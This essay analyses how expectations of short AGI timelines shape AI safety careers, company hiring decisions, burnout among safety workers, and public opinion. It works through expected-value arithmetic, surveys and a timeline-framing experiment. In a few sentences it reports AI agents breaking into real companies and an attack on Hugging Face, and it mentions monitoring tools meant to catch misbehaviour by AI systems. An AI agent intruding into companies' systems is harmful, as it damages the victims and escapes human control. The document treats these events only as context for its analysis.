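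The claim about open jobs is easier to check. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a small personal project, collected 69 roles from the hiring systems of AI safety organisations. Only 11 listed a minimum level of experience. Among those, the median minimum was four years, and hardly any required two years or less. The sample is tiny, but it fits what employers have told 80,000 Hours about their shortages, which include operations staff, such as managers and accountants, and people who can write or work with the press. Qureshi (2026), summarising her interview with Todd, adds that METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter.

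The premise therefore holds better for a 40-year-old accountant than for a 20-year-old student. Todd's own advice roughly matches this. He thinks people under 24 should typically focus on gaining skills, connections and credentials, and people over 30 on using the skills they have.

### Start now or train first

Todd also writes in the primer that spending a year to become 30 per cent more productive is probably worthwhile. Whether he is right depends on how many years remain to make AI go well.

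Suppose someone can either start now and produce one unit of useful work a year, or train for a year, producing nothing, and then produce 1.3 units a year. If the window lasts T years, starting now yields T units and training first yields 1.3 × (T − 1). The two are equal when 0.3T = 1.3, so starting now yields more only if the window is shorter than about 4.3 years.

| Length of window | Start now | Train for a year first |
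|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 2.6 |
| 4 years | 4 | 3.9 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5.2 |
| 10 years | 10 | 11.7 |
| 15 years | 15 | 18.2 |

T is the planning period, not the number of years until AGI. 80,000 Hours recommends using 4 to 15 years, because Todd allows three to five years for AGI to arrive and expects unusually good opportunities to continue for some time afterwards. Training first and joining now are almost equally good if T is four years, but training is much better if T is 15.

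She doesn't know T. Suppose she thinks the window is three years with probability p, and ten years otherwise. Starting now yields 3p + 10(1 − p) units on average, and training first yields 2.6p + 11.7(1 − p), so starting now is better only if p is above about 0.81. Even if she thinks a three-year window is quite likely, she should usually train, because training loses her 0.4 units if the window is short, while starting at once loses her 1.7 if it is long.

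All this assumes that every year's work is worth the same, but 80,000 Hours has given reasons to think earlier work is worth more and reasons to think it is worth less. When it changed its strategy in 2025, it described a window of opportunity to influence AGI "before laws and norms are set in place", which suggests that early work counts for more. Suppose each year's work is worth 20 per cent less than the previous year's. Over ten years, starting now then yields 4.46 units and training first yields 4.50. Over three years, starting now yields 2.44 and training first 1.87. Starting now is then the better choice if she gives the three-year window more than about a 6 per cent chance. If the value of work falls by more than about 23 per cent a year, starting now is better however long the window is.

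Todd expects the pivotal moments to come with the first systems able to lock in the future. That favors training instead, because it makes the last years more valuable than the earlier ones. If the final year is worth more than about 2.3 ordinary years, training is the better choice even in a three-year window, whatever the value of p.

Two people can therefore agree about timelines and still give a student opposite advice. Whether influence comes early or late can matter more than whether the window is three years or ten, but there is much less evidence about it. The timing probably depends on the job. Someone who wants to shape the first technical standards has reason to hurry, while someone who hopes to advise a minister in a crisis has reason to earn ministers' trust first.

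In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd considered larger gambles than a year's training. Some people advise acting as if his fastest scenario were true, with AGI around 2028 to 2030. They argue that the world would be least prepared in that case, so each person's help would matter most, and that people could make new plans later if they turned out to be wrong. Todd countered that a student who has just started college might not graduate before 2029, and that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate.

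Using the lower figure, and assuming the student does nothing useful for AI on the way up, ten years of preparation followed by ten units a year yields 50 units in a 15-year window, against 15 for starting now. In a five-year window it yields nothing, against five. If those are the only two possibilities, the long career yields more on average if the 15-year window has more than a one-in-eight chance. This is a much better argument for patience than the 30 per cent example, although it relies on the student reaching an influential post, which most civil servants don't.

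As a compromise, Todd suggests planning for a future a little longer than the shortest scenario. He rejects the idea that most people should plan for "three years or nothing". A person's ability to help rises with time while the leverage of AI work falls, and he puts the best year where the two curves cross. But if impact is ability multiplied by leverage, it peaks when ability is growing by the same percentage as leverage is shrinking, which may not be where the curves cross. The likelihood of each scenario also matters. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates likelihood from leverage, which it defines as the impact a strategy would have if a given timeline came true. The paper describes itself as a rough research note and expresses limited confidence in its conclusions.

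### Which actions help

The calculations so far all assume that the recruit's work does good, which is the weakest part of the recruiting argument. In the primer for 80,000 Hours, Todd acknowledges that it is extremely hard to know whether one's work makes things better or worse, and writes that people who feel confident probably haven't thought carefully enough.

Suppose a job has a 60 per cent chance of doing one unit of good a year and a 40 per cent chance of doing one unit of harm. Its expected value is 0.2 units a year. If the two chances are equal, the expected value is zero, and greater danger or a shorter window can't raise it, because each increases the possible harm as much as the possible good.

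In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers widely regard this as safety work because it makes models easier to control. It also makes them more useful, and 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) notes that it has arguably sped up the whole field. Slowing AI down can also backfire, because if companies keep accumulating chips during a slowdown, progress afterwards could be faster and more dangerous than it would have been without the slowdown.

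Karnofsky ended his 2021 series on "the most important century" with *Call to Vigilance* rather than the usual call to action. He thought there were too many open questions about which actions help and which harm, so he asked readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He asked them instead to take any steps that looked robustly good and otherwise put themselves in a better position to act later, for instance by learning about AI, meeting others with the same concern and moving their careers towards it when they saw a chance. His one immediate request was that they fill in a form, so that he could find them when someone needed their skills.

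His forecast at the time gave transformative AI somewhat more than a 10 per cent chance by 2036 and about a 50 per cent chance by 2060, so waiting seemed to sacrifice fairly little. But vigilance can make sense on a much shorter timeline if people use the time to learn rather than just worry. If a year of study raises the chance that a job helps from 60 to 70 per cent, and a job that doesn't help does equal harm, the job's expected value doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 units a year. Studying first then produces more expected value in any window longer than two years.

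Todd has some experience of what people can lose by waiting. He told 80,000 Hours that the organisation issued a small call to action on AI in 2015 or 2016, when OpenAI was new and DeepMind's AlphaGo program had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. He kept building effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, because it suited his skills and its members could later switch to whichever problem proved most pressing. Now he almost wishes he had followed the advice, since the people who did are often high up in governments, non-profits and safety teams. But he is judging in hindsight, and if AI had stalled in 2017, he would probably be glad he waited.

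Karnofsky no longer thinks useful work is hard to find. In July 2025 he told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the field now had many well-defined projects, and he listed 39 that excited him. People working on them can usually tell whether they have solved the problem they set themselves, which they often couldn't in 2021. That answers only part of his old worry, because an engineer who can measure whether a new monitoring tool catches more misbehaviour by an AI system still can't measure whether the tool will give her company the confidence to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

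A further objection is that people should time their actions by when they can intervene, not by when they expect disaster. If a regulator accepts comments on a draft rule until March, an expert should comment by then whether she expects AGI in 2029 or 2045. The harms from AI also arrive at different speeds, and people can undo only some of them, so one date is a poor guide to all of them.

Events can create an opportunity that no forecast of AGI would have suggested. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a pace, according to a translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. That opportunity depends on how long executives and politicians stay alarmed. Timelines are still useful for slow projects, such as a doctorate or a treaty.

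### Joining a company because others would be worse

Some of the best-paid and best-equipped jobs for people worried about AI are at the companies that build the most advanced systems. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. His defence of such jobs depends on what he thinks Anthropic's competitors would do in its absence.

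He told Wiblin he thinks too many AI companies have no wish to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or perhaps don't care about them. Critics, he said, imagine that every company would like to slow down and races only because the others do. He agrees that joining in would be wrong if that were true, just as it is wrong to drop litter because everyone else does. But he thinks the companies that don't want to slow down would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to hire. Even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he would expect progress to slow only slightly, and he thinks the loss of careful people would outweigh that benefit.

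He also believes a leading company can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't, for example by making safety measures so cheap that its rivals adopt them. He compares this with a campaign that Open Philanthropy funded against keeping hens in cages. Food companies soon gave in to small protests and pledged to buy cage-free eggs, and he estimates they have kept about half of those pledges, perhaps more. He doubts campaigners could have changed the law so quickly.

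Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and told Wiblin that he isn't a neutral party. He doesn't think everyone who cares about AI safety should work at Anthropic. His view that a careful company can influence the rest has some independent support. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safeguards to its models' abilities led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. Company staff can also study more powerful models than most outside researchers can.

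His view of the competitors is harder to defend than it was in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing the letter in which staff asked for the means to slow down together. This doesn't refute him, because endorsing a letter is easy and the staff didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. But if some competitors would slow down as part of an agreement, the race is at least partly a coordination problem, which he denies.

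The main argument against joining an AI company is that the recruit's work leaves everyone less time to make AI go well. In an article updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours says it thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up the arrival of transformative AI, even those in marketing or fundraising, because they help the company grow.

Whether joining an AI company to work on safety does more good than harm depends almost entirely on how much the company changes the date of AGI, which no one can observe. Suppose 5,000 people work on the risks of AI, and a company with 5,000 employees brings AGI forward by a year. Those working on the risks lose 5,000 person-years of work, or one year for each company employee. The average employee must then add at least a year's worth of safety work to make up for the loss. If, without the company, competitors would have hired most of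 the same people and built AGI only a month later, the loss falls to one month per employee.

Recruits sometimes make a smaller version of Karnofsky's argument, that someone else would take the job anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this weak. The companies pay high salaries and hire quickly, which suggests that they are short of talented people. The person they choose would therefore probably do the work better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. The same argument also discounts the good a recruit can do on a safety team, because someone else would have filled that job too.

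As a rule of thumb, the organisation advises against work whose main effects include speeding up transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely. It allows exceptions, and it views jobs in safety research, information security and some areas of policy more favourably. One part of the 2024 advice is now outdated. It treated improvements made after a model's initial training as less likely to bring transformative AI closer. Soon afterwards, Todd's primer listed reinforcement learning for reasoning, which companies add after initial training, among the main causes of recent progress.

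A job at a company can also change the person who takes it. In its advice, 80,000 Hours mentions the influence of colleagues' attitudes and pay that makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff promise not to criticise it. That July, the forum post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argued that groups worried about AI shouldn't help such a reckless company recruit. A commenter on another post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, wrote that advice of this kind had drawn ethically motivated people away from universities, which could otherwise have supplied independent critics and government advisers. Karnofsky's comparison of careful and careless companies doesn't include that loss.

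Coxon rejected the argument for staying after training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for a total of three years. In the post that Yeniçağ translates, he says that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to build the technology themselves. He calls this an arrogant gamble that people should take only if they are extraordinarily confident there is no better path. He had seen no case of Anthropic compromising safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, but he feared that the pressure to win would make it cut corners later. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested.

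Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic is trying its best but doesn't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence safe and isn't clearly on track to have one.

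If superintelligence is coming whatever Anthropic does, it may still be better for Hubinger to work on the problem there than for someone less worried to do it. But a recruit who accepts his assessment can't assume that the most careful company is careful enough. Before joining, she should ask whether her work would make the missing plan more likely or mainly make Anthropic need it sooner.

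## What does the pressure do to the people who feel it?

People who change jobs because they believe little time remains must then live with that belief, often for years. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon (2022) asked how much of ordinary life it makes sense to give up because of such a belief. She had been thinking about AI risk since about 2008, and various people had told her they had put parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency.

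### How much to give up

Salamon thinks the length of the emergency matters because people can borrow from their own future only briefly. Someone with five hours to finish a task may gain by skipping a night's sleep, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping as usual. The same goes for skipping exercise, asking friends for favours and running up credit-card debt, though people can keep some of these up for longer than others.

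It also matters whether people know what would help. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage can sensibly take on long hours in a mind-numbing job, because she knows what the money will do. Without such knowledge, Salamon argues, people do better to protect their health, friendships and general skills, which are likely to be useful whatever turns out to be needed. She thought people lacked that knowledge about AI, because the worst danger might come in two years or in more than thirty, and nobody had a clear idea of how to make AI safe.

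Her advice relies more on the poor map than on the dates, so the shorter forecasts since 2022 don't refute it. A better map would weaken it, though. If Karnofsky's 39 well-defined projects are as useful as he thinks, an engineer now has more reason to work long hours than in 2022.

A commenter called Buck defended long hours for some people, even at the risk of permanent burnout. He wrote that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. Such a person might be right to take that risk, especially if many others will join the field later and make her later work matter less.

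On hours alone, he has a point. Someone who works 60 hours a week and has an even chance of burning out permanently after two years can expect to average 42 hours a week over five years and 36 over ten, both more than a colleague who works a steady 35. But if every hour beyond the 35th is worth only half as much, her averages fall to the equivalent of about 33 and 28.5 hours, and the steady colleague does better over both periods.

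Most of Salamon's reply is about the value of the extra hours. She would agree with Buck if everything depended on one engineering project lasting a year or two. In a confused field, she would rather have people who notice when a project has stopped making sense, and she expects people who average 35 hours a week to be better at that. She had also made a bet like his. In 2009 she decided that she only needed to work hard for five years, perhaps ten, because by then she would be a negligible part of the effort. Thirteen years later, she still didn't think she was negligible.

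An organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, suspects that many activists tell themselves they only have to keep going for three years, by which time they will either have succeeded or be dead. Some become so exhausted that they start to see an advantage in dying. New volunteers get frustrated with protests, which start small and take a lot of cooperation, and hope instead that a single video will go viral. When the organiser defends a plan that takes three to six years, they complain that planning on that timescale means not taking the danger seriously.

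One reader asked whether this meant that nobody should work on the shortest timelines. The organiser asked in reply whether the volunteers were really working on them or just panicking, and said that if nothing could succeed within three years, people should do things that take longer. That is good advice unless a volunteer has a plan for those three years, such as winning a particular vote next spring. The volunteers had also disagreed with the organiser's strategy, and they might describe the dispute differently.

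### How urgent claims spread

Salamon was less sure of her explanation of how false emergencies spread, so she cut it from her essay and posted it as a comment. In her account, a message lasts only if people repeat it. People who believe a problem is an emergency feel justified in spending an evening on it and annoying their friends about it, so an urgent message reaches more people than a calm one. People in a hurry are also less likely to check the argument before passing it on. The next listener may then hear it from several alarmed people and take their alarm as evidence, although none of them has checked it. After enough rounds, the claims most people hear are the ones that made earlier listeners hurry most.

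A claim that people repeat slightly more often soon reaches far more people, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. If everyone who hears that AI will become dangerous within thirty years tells one other person, and everyone who hears "within three years" tells one and a half on average, then in the tenth round the second claim reaches about 58 new people for every one that the first reaches.

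As Salamon says, an urgent claim can spread in this way and still be true. She suggests treating a demand for urgent action with the caution that most people apply to requests for money. She also separates the claim that something is going badly from the claim that you should exhaust yourself doing a particular thing about it. A listener who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the danger is real, and a 30 per cent chance that the proposed action would help if it is, should put the chance that both are true at 18 per cent.

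Outsiders sometimes cannot check a warning. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Fortune (2026) complained that he gave no specific examples of what had gone wrong.

The psychology behind this account is second-hand. Salamon says she has been told that con artists rush their victims, and that research found people more prone to most biases when hurried. But laboratory experiments on time pressure usually give people seconds or minutes to answer. That is closer to the situation of someone whose caller demands an immediate bank transfer than to that of a student who hears that AGI is three years away and has a weekend to look into it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a deadline years away makes people reason worse.

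### A date for thinking again

In mid-2025 a long-standing member of LessWrong, the forum where Salamon had published her essay, proposed that worried people consider chilling out in 2028. If the situation that January still felt much as it had in 2025, they should stop and reconsider their focus on doom. The writer compared this to a stop-loss order, in which an investor decides in advance to sell if a price falls to a set level. The writer argued that fear helps people get out of a burning house, but if the house is slowly sinking into quicksand, fear just exhausts them and they are still trapped.

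The writer also suspected, without offering evidence, that many worried people were expressing pain from early childhood. Several commenters doubted this, and one objected that whether an uncontrolled superintelligence is dangerous has nothing to do with anyone's childhood. Another suggested using a standard mood questionnaire or heart-rate data from people's watches to see whether they feel worse once they are convinced of the danger.

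The best objection was that 2028 was too early. One commenter had the impression that most people with fairly short timelines thought AGI would most likely arrive between about 2032 and 2037, so an ordinary 2028 would contradict few of them. The writer had spent 14 years in the community but had not known this, having heard almost entirely from people worried about the next few years. This is a small piece of evidence for Salamon's mechanism, since the shortest forecasts had crowded out the others.

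A more innocent explanation is that if AGI is coming soon, people must act now, so it makes sense to talk about that possibility more than its probability alone would justify. Another commenter accepted this but saw no reason to expect frightening forecasts to naturally attract the right amount of attention. One "AI 2027" author replied that he really had thought the timeline was that short, so at least some of the short forecasts were sincere.

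If AGI has not arrived by 2028, what people should conclude depends on what they had predicted. Someone who had given it a 20 per cent chance by then, a 40 per cent chance between 2028 and 2035, and a 40 per cent chance of coming later or never should now give the last two 50 per cent each. Her estimate for AGI by 2035 has fallen from 60 per cent to 50, but the years just ahead look more dangerous than before, because her estimate for AGI between 2028 and 2035 has risen from 40 per cent to 50. Someone who had given AGI an 80 per cent chance by 2028 has much more reason to doubt his forecasting method.

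One commenter thought 2032 or 2034 might be a reasonable date for the review, because they expected growth in computing power to slow around 2030 if AGI had not arrived. Another preferred to adjust a little as each piece of evidence came in. A third thought it was backwards to work flat out now and relax in 2028, since the effort would matter most near the end. The writer's condition, that January 2028 feel much like mid-2025, already looks unlikely to be met. By November 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies, and METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before.

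### Burnout

Evidence of lasting harm is mostly testimony. Salamon could name five people who had told her they could no longer have serious hobbies, and she guessed there were about 20 more. Salamon herself wanted a child around 2016 but decided to wait, because she thought AI timelines were short and that she could help. Most of the people she consulted thought her reasoning was sound. She later found it difficult to care about anything, which she attributes partly to that decision.

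The psychology writer Spencer Greenberg surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, and discussed the results with 80,000 Hours in 2026. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Among those who answered, 68 per cent had trouble switching off from work, 59 per cent had some experience of burnout, and 45 per cent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. About half said their difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

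People who were struggling may have been more likely to answer, and even a random sample of 80 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The published results also don't separate people who expect AGI in three years from those who expect it in thirty, or from those who work on factory farming and may have no view on when it will arrive. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a 2026 forum post about the survey, lists hopelessness or depression at 29 per cent and fear of death at 22 per cent. If dread of extinction were the main problem, these figures would probably be higher than the figure for trouble switching off, which any demanding job can cause.

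A commenter on the post compared the results with figures an AI model had found for young academics. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51 per cent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, compared with 45 per cent in Greenberg's survey who had considered leaving or cutting back. The questions differ, but the similar figures make it harder to blame AI. Burnout among tech workers in general also rose by 11 percentage points in a year, according to Lenny's Newsletter (2026).

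Insecure jobs could explain some of the strain. Many people in AI safety move between fellowships that last about three months. About a fifth of 647 alumni of such programmes had done more than one. People who have to reapply for work several times a year have reason to be anxious, whatever they believe about AGI.

Short timelines probably still add to the strain. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, had spoken to a couple of therapists whose patients mostly work on existential risks. The therapists described a constant low-level state of emergency, and a cycle in which people sprint, neglect themselves and crash. Greenberg thinks fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, not for years of work. But taking people away from the work might not calm them. Rodriguez (2026) notes that some respondents said starting something concrete had reduced their anxiety.

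Figures on how many people leave the field are even scarcer. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni remain in the field. That figure is a poor measure of exhaustion, because some who stayed may be exhausted and some who left may have failed to find a job. MATS followed 18 fellows after an extended stay, and three were unemployed five months later.

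### Leaving university

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, which retells a Forbes report. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club, said that if AI is about to automate your career, every year at college is a year taken from it.

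Blair's fear is a reason to help prevent the disaster, while his worry would apply equally to someone planning a career unrelated to AI, such as accounting. Both reasons depend heavily on when AGI arrives, since having more time usually favours training first. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely. If he is right, Blair could have finished her degree and still started work before it arrived.

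Fear of extinction can also keep students away from AI. *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm* reports that some high-school students who took courses designed by the education company Kira Learning were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might wipe out humanity, and they wanted no part in that. The report comes from an interested party. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion said they knew a student who had planned to work on AI safety but took on far too much, because everyone seemed to be working at full speed, and had a breakdown.

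These are only anecdotes. There seem to be no figures on how many students have left university or chosen another subject because they expect AGI soon.

### More people and more money

About 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. *Field Building Analysis*, a page in an online reference work, puts annual growth since 2020 at 21 per cent for technical staff and 30 per cent for everyone else, and philanthropic funding at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. Salamon wrote in 2022 that the money available had matched her highest hopes from 2008, and that more people cared than she had expected. She was disappointed that so few of them were making films or doing varied kinds of science while still paying attention to AI.

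The staff numbers are rough estimates of how many people work at organisations that present themselves as doing AI safety, so they leave out many academics who do the same research under another name. They also include some people at broader institutes who mostly study other things.

Urgency can't explain all of this growth. The number of technical staff fits a curve rising by about 21 per cent a year from 2010, long before anyone publicised a deadline of a few years. Growth in non-technical work sped up around 2023, the year of the two open letters, but that was also when millions of people first used ChatGPT and saw what AI could do. Governments hired about 135 of the roughly 700 extra people, through British, European and American public bodies set up in 2023 and 2024. To measure the effect of urgency, someone would have to ask recruits what persuaded them, or compare similar groups who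 had heard different dates.

More people now want to work in AI safety than the field can employ. The MATS fellowship accepted about 15 per cent of applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted 4 to 7 per cent, according to figures a commenter collected under *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*. People who run such programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, about twice the number of full-time staff counted in the field a year earlier. Employers told MATS that they mainly want senior people who need little supervision. More warnings that time is short will therefore mostly add applicants, unless they also reach experienced managers or persuade donors to pay for more jobs.

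## Does telling the public that time is short change what it wants done?

Campaigners who publicise the claim that only a few years remain to make AI go well hope that some people who hear it will vote, sign petitions or complain to their representatives in response. Researchers measure concern, policy support, priority and action separately, and a message can raise concern without changing the other three. A voter who worries about AI is concerned. If she also favours a law that makes companies test new models before release, that is policy support. AI is a priority for her only if she cares about that law more than about rents or fuel prices when she votes, and she takes action if, for example, she phones her senator.

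### What people already want

A warning can change few minds where most people already agree with it. In an Associated Press-NORC poll of October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and people under 30 were more worried than people over 60. A month earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

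These answers show concern and some policy support, but they don't show which goals people would put first, because respondents could call every goal important. Most said that protecting workers, limiting environmental harm and growing the economy were important too.

AI comes much lower on the list of concerns when a survey makes people rank problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States and four in Europe. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The survey took place a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so AI may have risen in the ranking since, but the October poll can't show whether it has.

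A voter who did put AI first would also have trouble deciding how to vote. Two-thirds of Americans disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI, yet few think either party would handle it better. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported the same poll alongside a photograph of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall. The photograph is a fair illustration of how much more effort it takes to protest for an afternoon than to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, though one photograph proves nothing about turnout.

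It is harder to find out how soon the public expects advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey that asked when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. This suggests that most people have not heard, or do not accept, that time is short.

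Yet the public's forecast for the end of 2026 was close to everyone else's. The horizon was 1.5 hours in April, and the public expected it to reach 3 hours by December, while the experts said 3.4 and the superforecasters 3.5. The public's two medians imply that the horizon would double in eight months and then take more than seven years for each further doubling. Few respondents can have worked out one answer from the other, and the 2037 date probably reflects a general sense that it will take a long time more than it does a forecast.

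Different wording produced very different dates in 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a survey from that year in which a representative sample of Americans were asked how many years away AGI was. The median guess was two. Someone who thought ChatGPT was already close to AGI would give a short answer. In the same survey, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. So a large share of Americans may have believed AGI was close, and supported drastic measures, two years before people in the five-country survey ranked AI below unemployment. The samples and questions differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the results give campaigners a reason to doubt that a nearer date would by itself make AI a priority.

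### An experiment with three dates

Polls can't show whether expecting AGI soon changes what people want done, because people who expect it soon also differ from others in age, education and interest in technology. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what each person reads. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2025), by Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, is the closest test so far.

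In March 2024, researchers divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text said this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group was given no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about job losses. They also rated several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and public money for retraining.

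The nearer dates generally made no difference to worry or to support for any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a text and compared them with the control group, they found slightly more concern about technological unemployment among the readers but no difference in policy preferences.

UC Merced's own account, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports that of the three texts taken individually, only the one that named 2060 raised worry by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because readers found it more believable. This doesn't show that the 2060 text worried people more than the 2026 text did. If the 2060 text had raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.09, only the first effect would be significant in a study of this size, even though the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

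UC Merced says which differences were significant but not how large they were. The number of participants gives a rough idea of what the experiment could have detected. With about 610 people in each group, and a policy that half of them support, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between two groups is about plus or minus 5.6 percentage points. The experiment therefore rules out a rise in support of more than about six points if the measured differences were close to zero, but only a rise of more than about 11 if they fell just short of significance. The calculation assumes groups of equal size and ignores any statistical adjustments, which would change the figures slightly.

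If the true effect were eight points, a study like this would find a statistically significant result about four times in five. It would usually miss an effect of three points, which is small by the standards of psychology research but could decide a close referendum. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that a short timeline transforms public opinion, but weak evidence against the idea that it helps a little.

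The dates also did little to change what participants expected. Those who read about fast progress predicted automation somewhat sooner, but their views on when jobs would disappear did not change meaningfully. The experiment therefore tested the effect of hearing a date rather than believing it. If a text persuaded one reader in ten that mass job losses were two years away, and that belief raised the reader's support for a basic income by 30 points, average support would rise by only three points. Someone could accept all of Menon and Zhang's findings and still think that believing in short timelines has dramatic effects, but they would have to explain how campaigners could produce that belief, since a statement attributed to experts didn't.

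The readers' doubts were reasonable, and those who dismissed the earliest date were right, since AI had not replaced teachers or nurses by late 2026. Participants in March 2024 also had much less evidence than they would have now, after two and a half years of better models and a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies. Reading one short text on a screen is also a poor substitute for a campaign, in which people hear a claim many times and from people they trust.

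Job loss is also a different threat from extinction. People who expect to lose their jobs may want benefits or retraining, or may decide that finding another job is their own responsibility. Retraining wouldn't help if AI killed everyone, so people who expect that might support a halt instead. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment, with its dates of 2026, 2030 and 2060, on extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

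The result does fit Zhang's earlier findings. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) summarises three experiments in which she made people more aware of automation at work. They became no more supportive of policies to prepare workers for it, and no less opposed to globalisation. The experiments predate ChatGPT, so scepticism about chatbots can't explain their results.

### Why a nearer date was expected to matter

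Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, an influential theory in psychology which holds that people think about nearby things in concrete detail and about remote things in general terms. Things can be remote in time or space, but also because they are socially different or unlikely. A clerk who hears that AI may take her job in 2060 would think vaguely about a changing economy, but if the date were 2026, she would picture the meeting at which her manager dismisses her. The vivid picture should make the threat feel more real, which should make her want more protection.

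Making a threat more vivid may not increase support for policies to address it. Early work on the theory proposed that people judge distant plans mainly by how desirable they are, and near ones more by how feasible they are. A reader told that mass unemployment will begin in two years might therefore think harder about who would pay for a basic income and whether any government could set one up in time. On that version of the theory, a short deadline could lower support for an ambitious policy, which could cancel out any support gained from vividness.

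The theory's basic claim is now in serious doubt. For *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025), 78 laboratories repeated or adapted the theory's standard experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between a concrete description of an everyday action and an abstract one that gave its purpose. For locking a door, the choice was between putting a key in the lock and securing the house. In the original 1998 study of distance in time, thinking about the distant future made answers more abstract by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect. In the repetition, with 2,941 participants, the difference was 0.08, with a confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.16.

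If the answers follow a bell curve, the original figure means there is a 74 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person thinking about the distant future would give more abstract answers than one thinking about the near future. With the new figure, the chance is 52 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. Differences in space and in probability had no detectable effect either. Social distance seemed to have the opposite effect to the one the theory predicts, until the researchers allowed for some answers sounding more pleasant than others.

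The replication's participants were mostly young, with a median age of 20, and it didn't measure worry or political views, so a near date could still affect those in some other way. Self-interest doesn't seem to be a strong influence. A 50-year-old can ignore a threat to her job in 2060, when she will be 86, yet the 2026 and 2030 texts didn't produce clearly more worry than the 2060 text. The replication does remove the main theoretical reason to expect that wording the date better would have produced an effect.

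### Messages about the danger

Campaigners have mostly tested descriptions of the danger rather than dates, so their studies can't show what effect a deadline has. The studies do suggest why a deadline might fail to persuade people, but all of them come from organisations or people with a stake in the answer.

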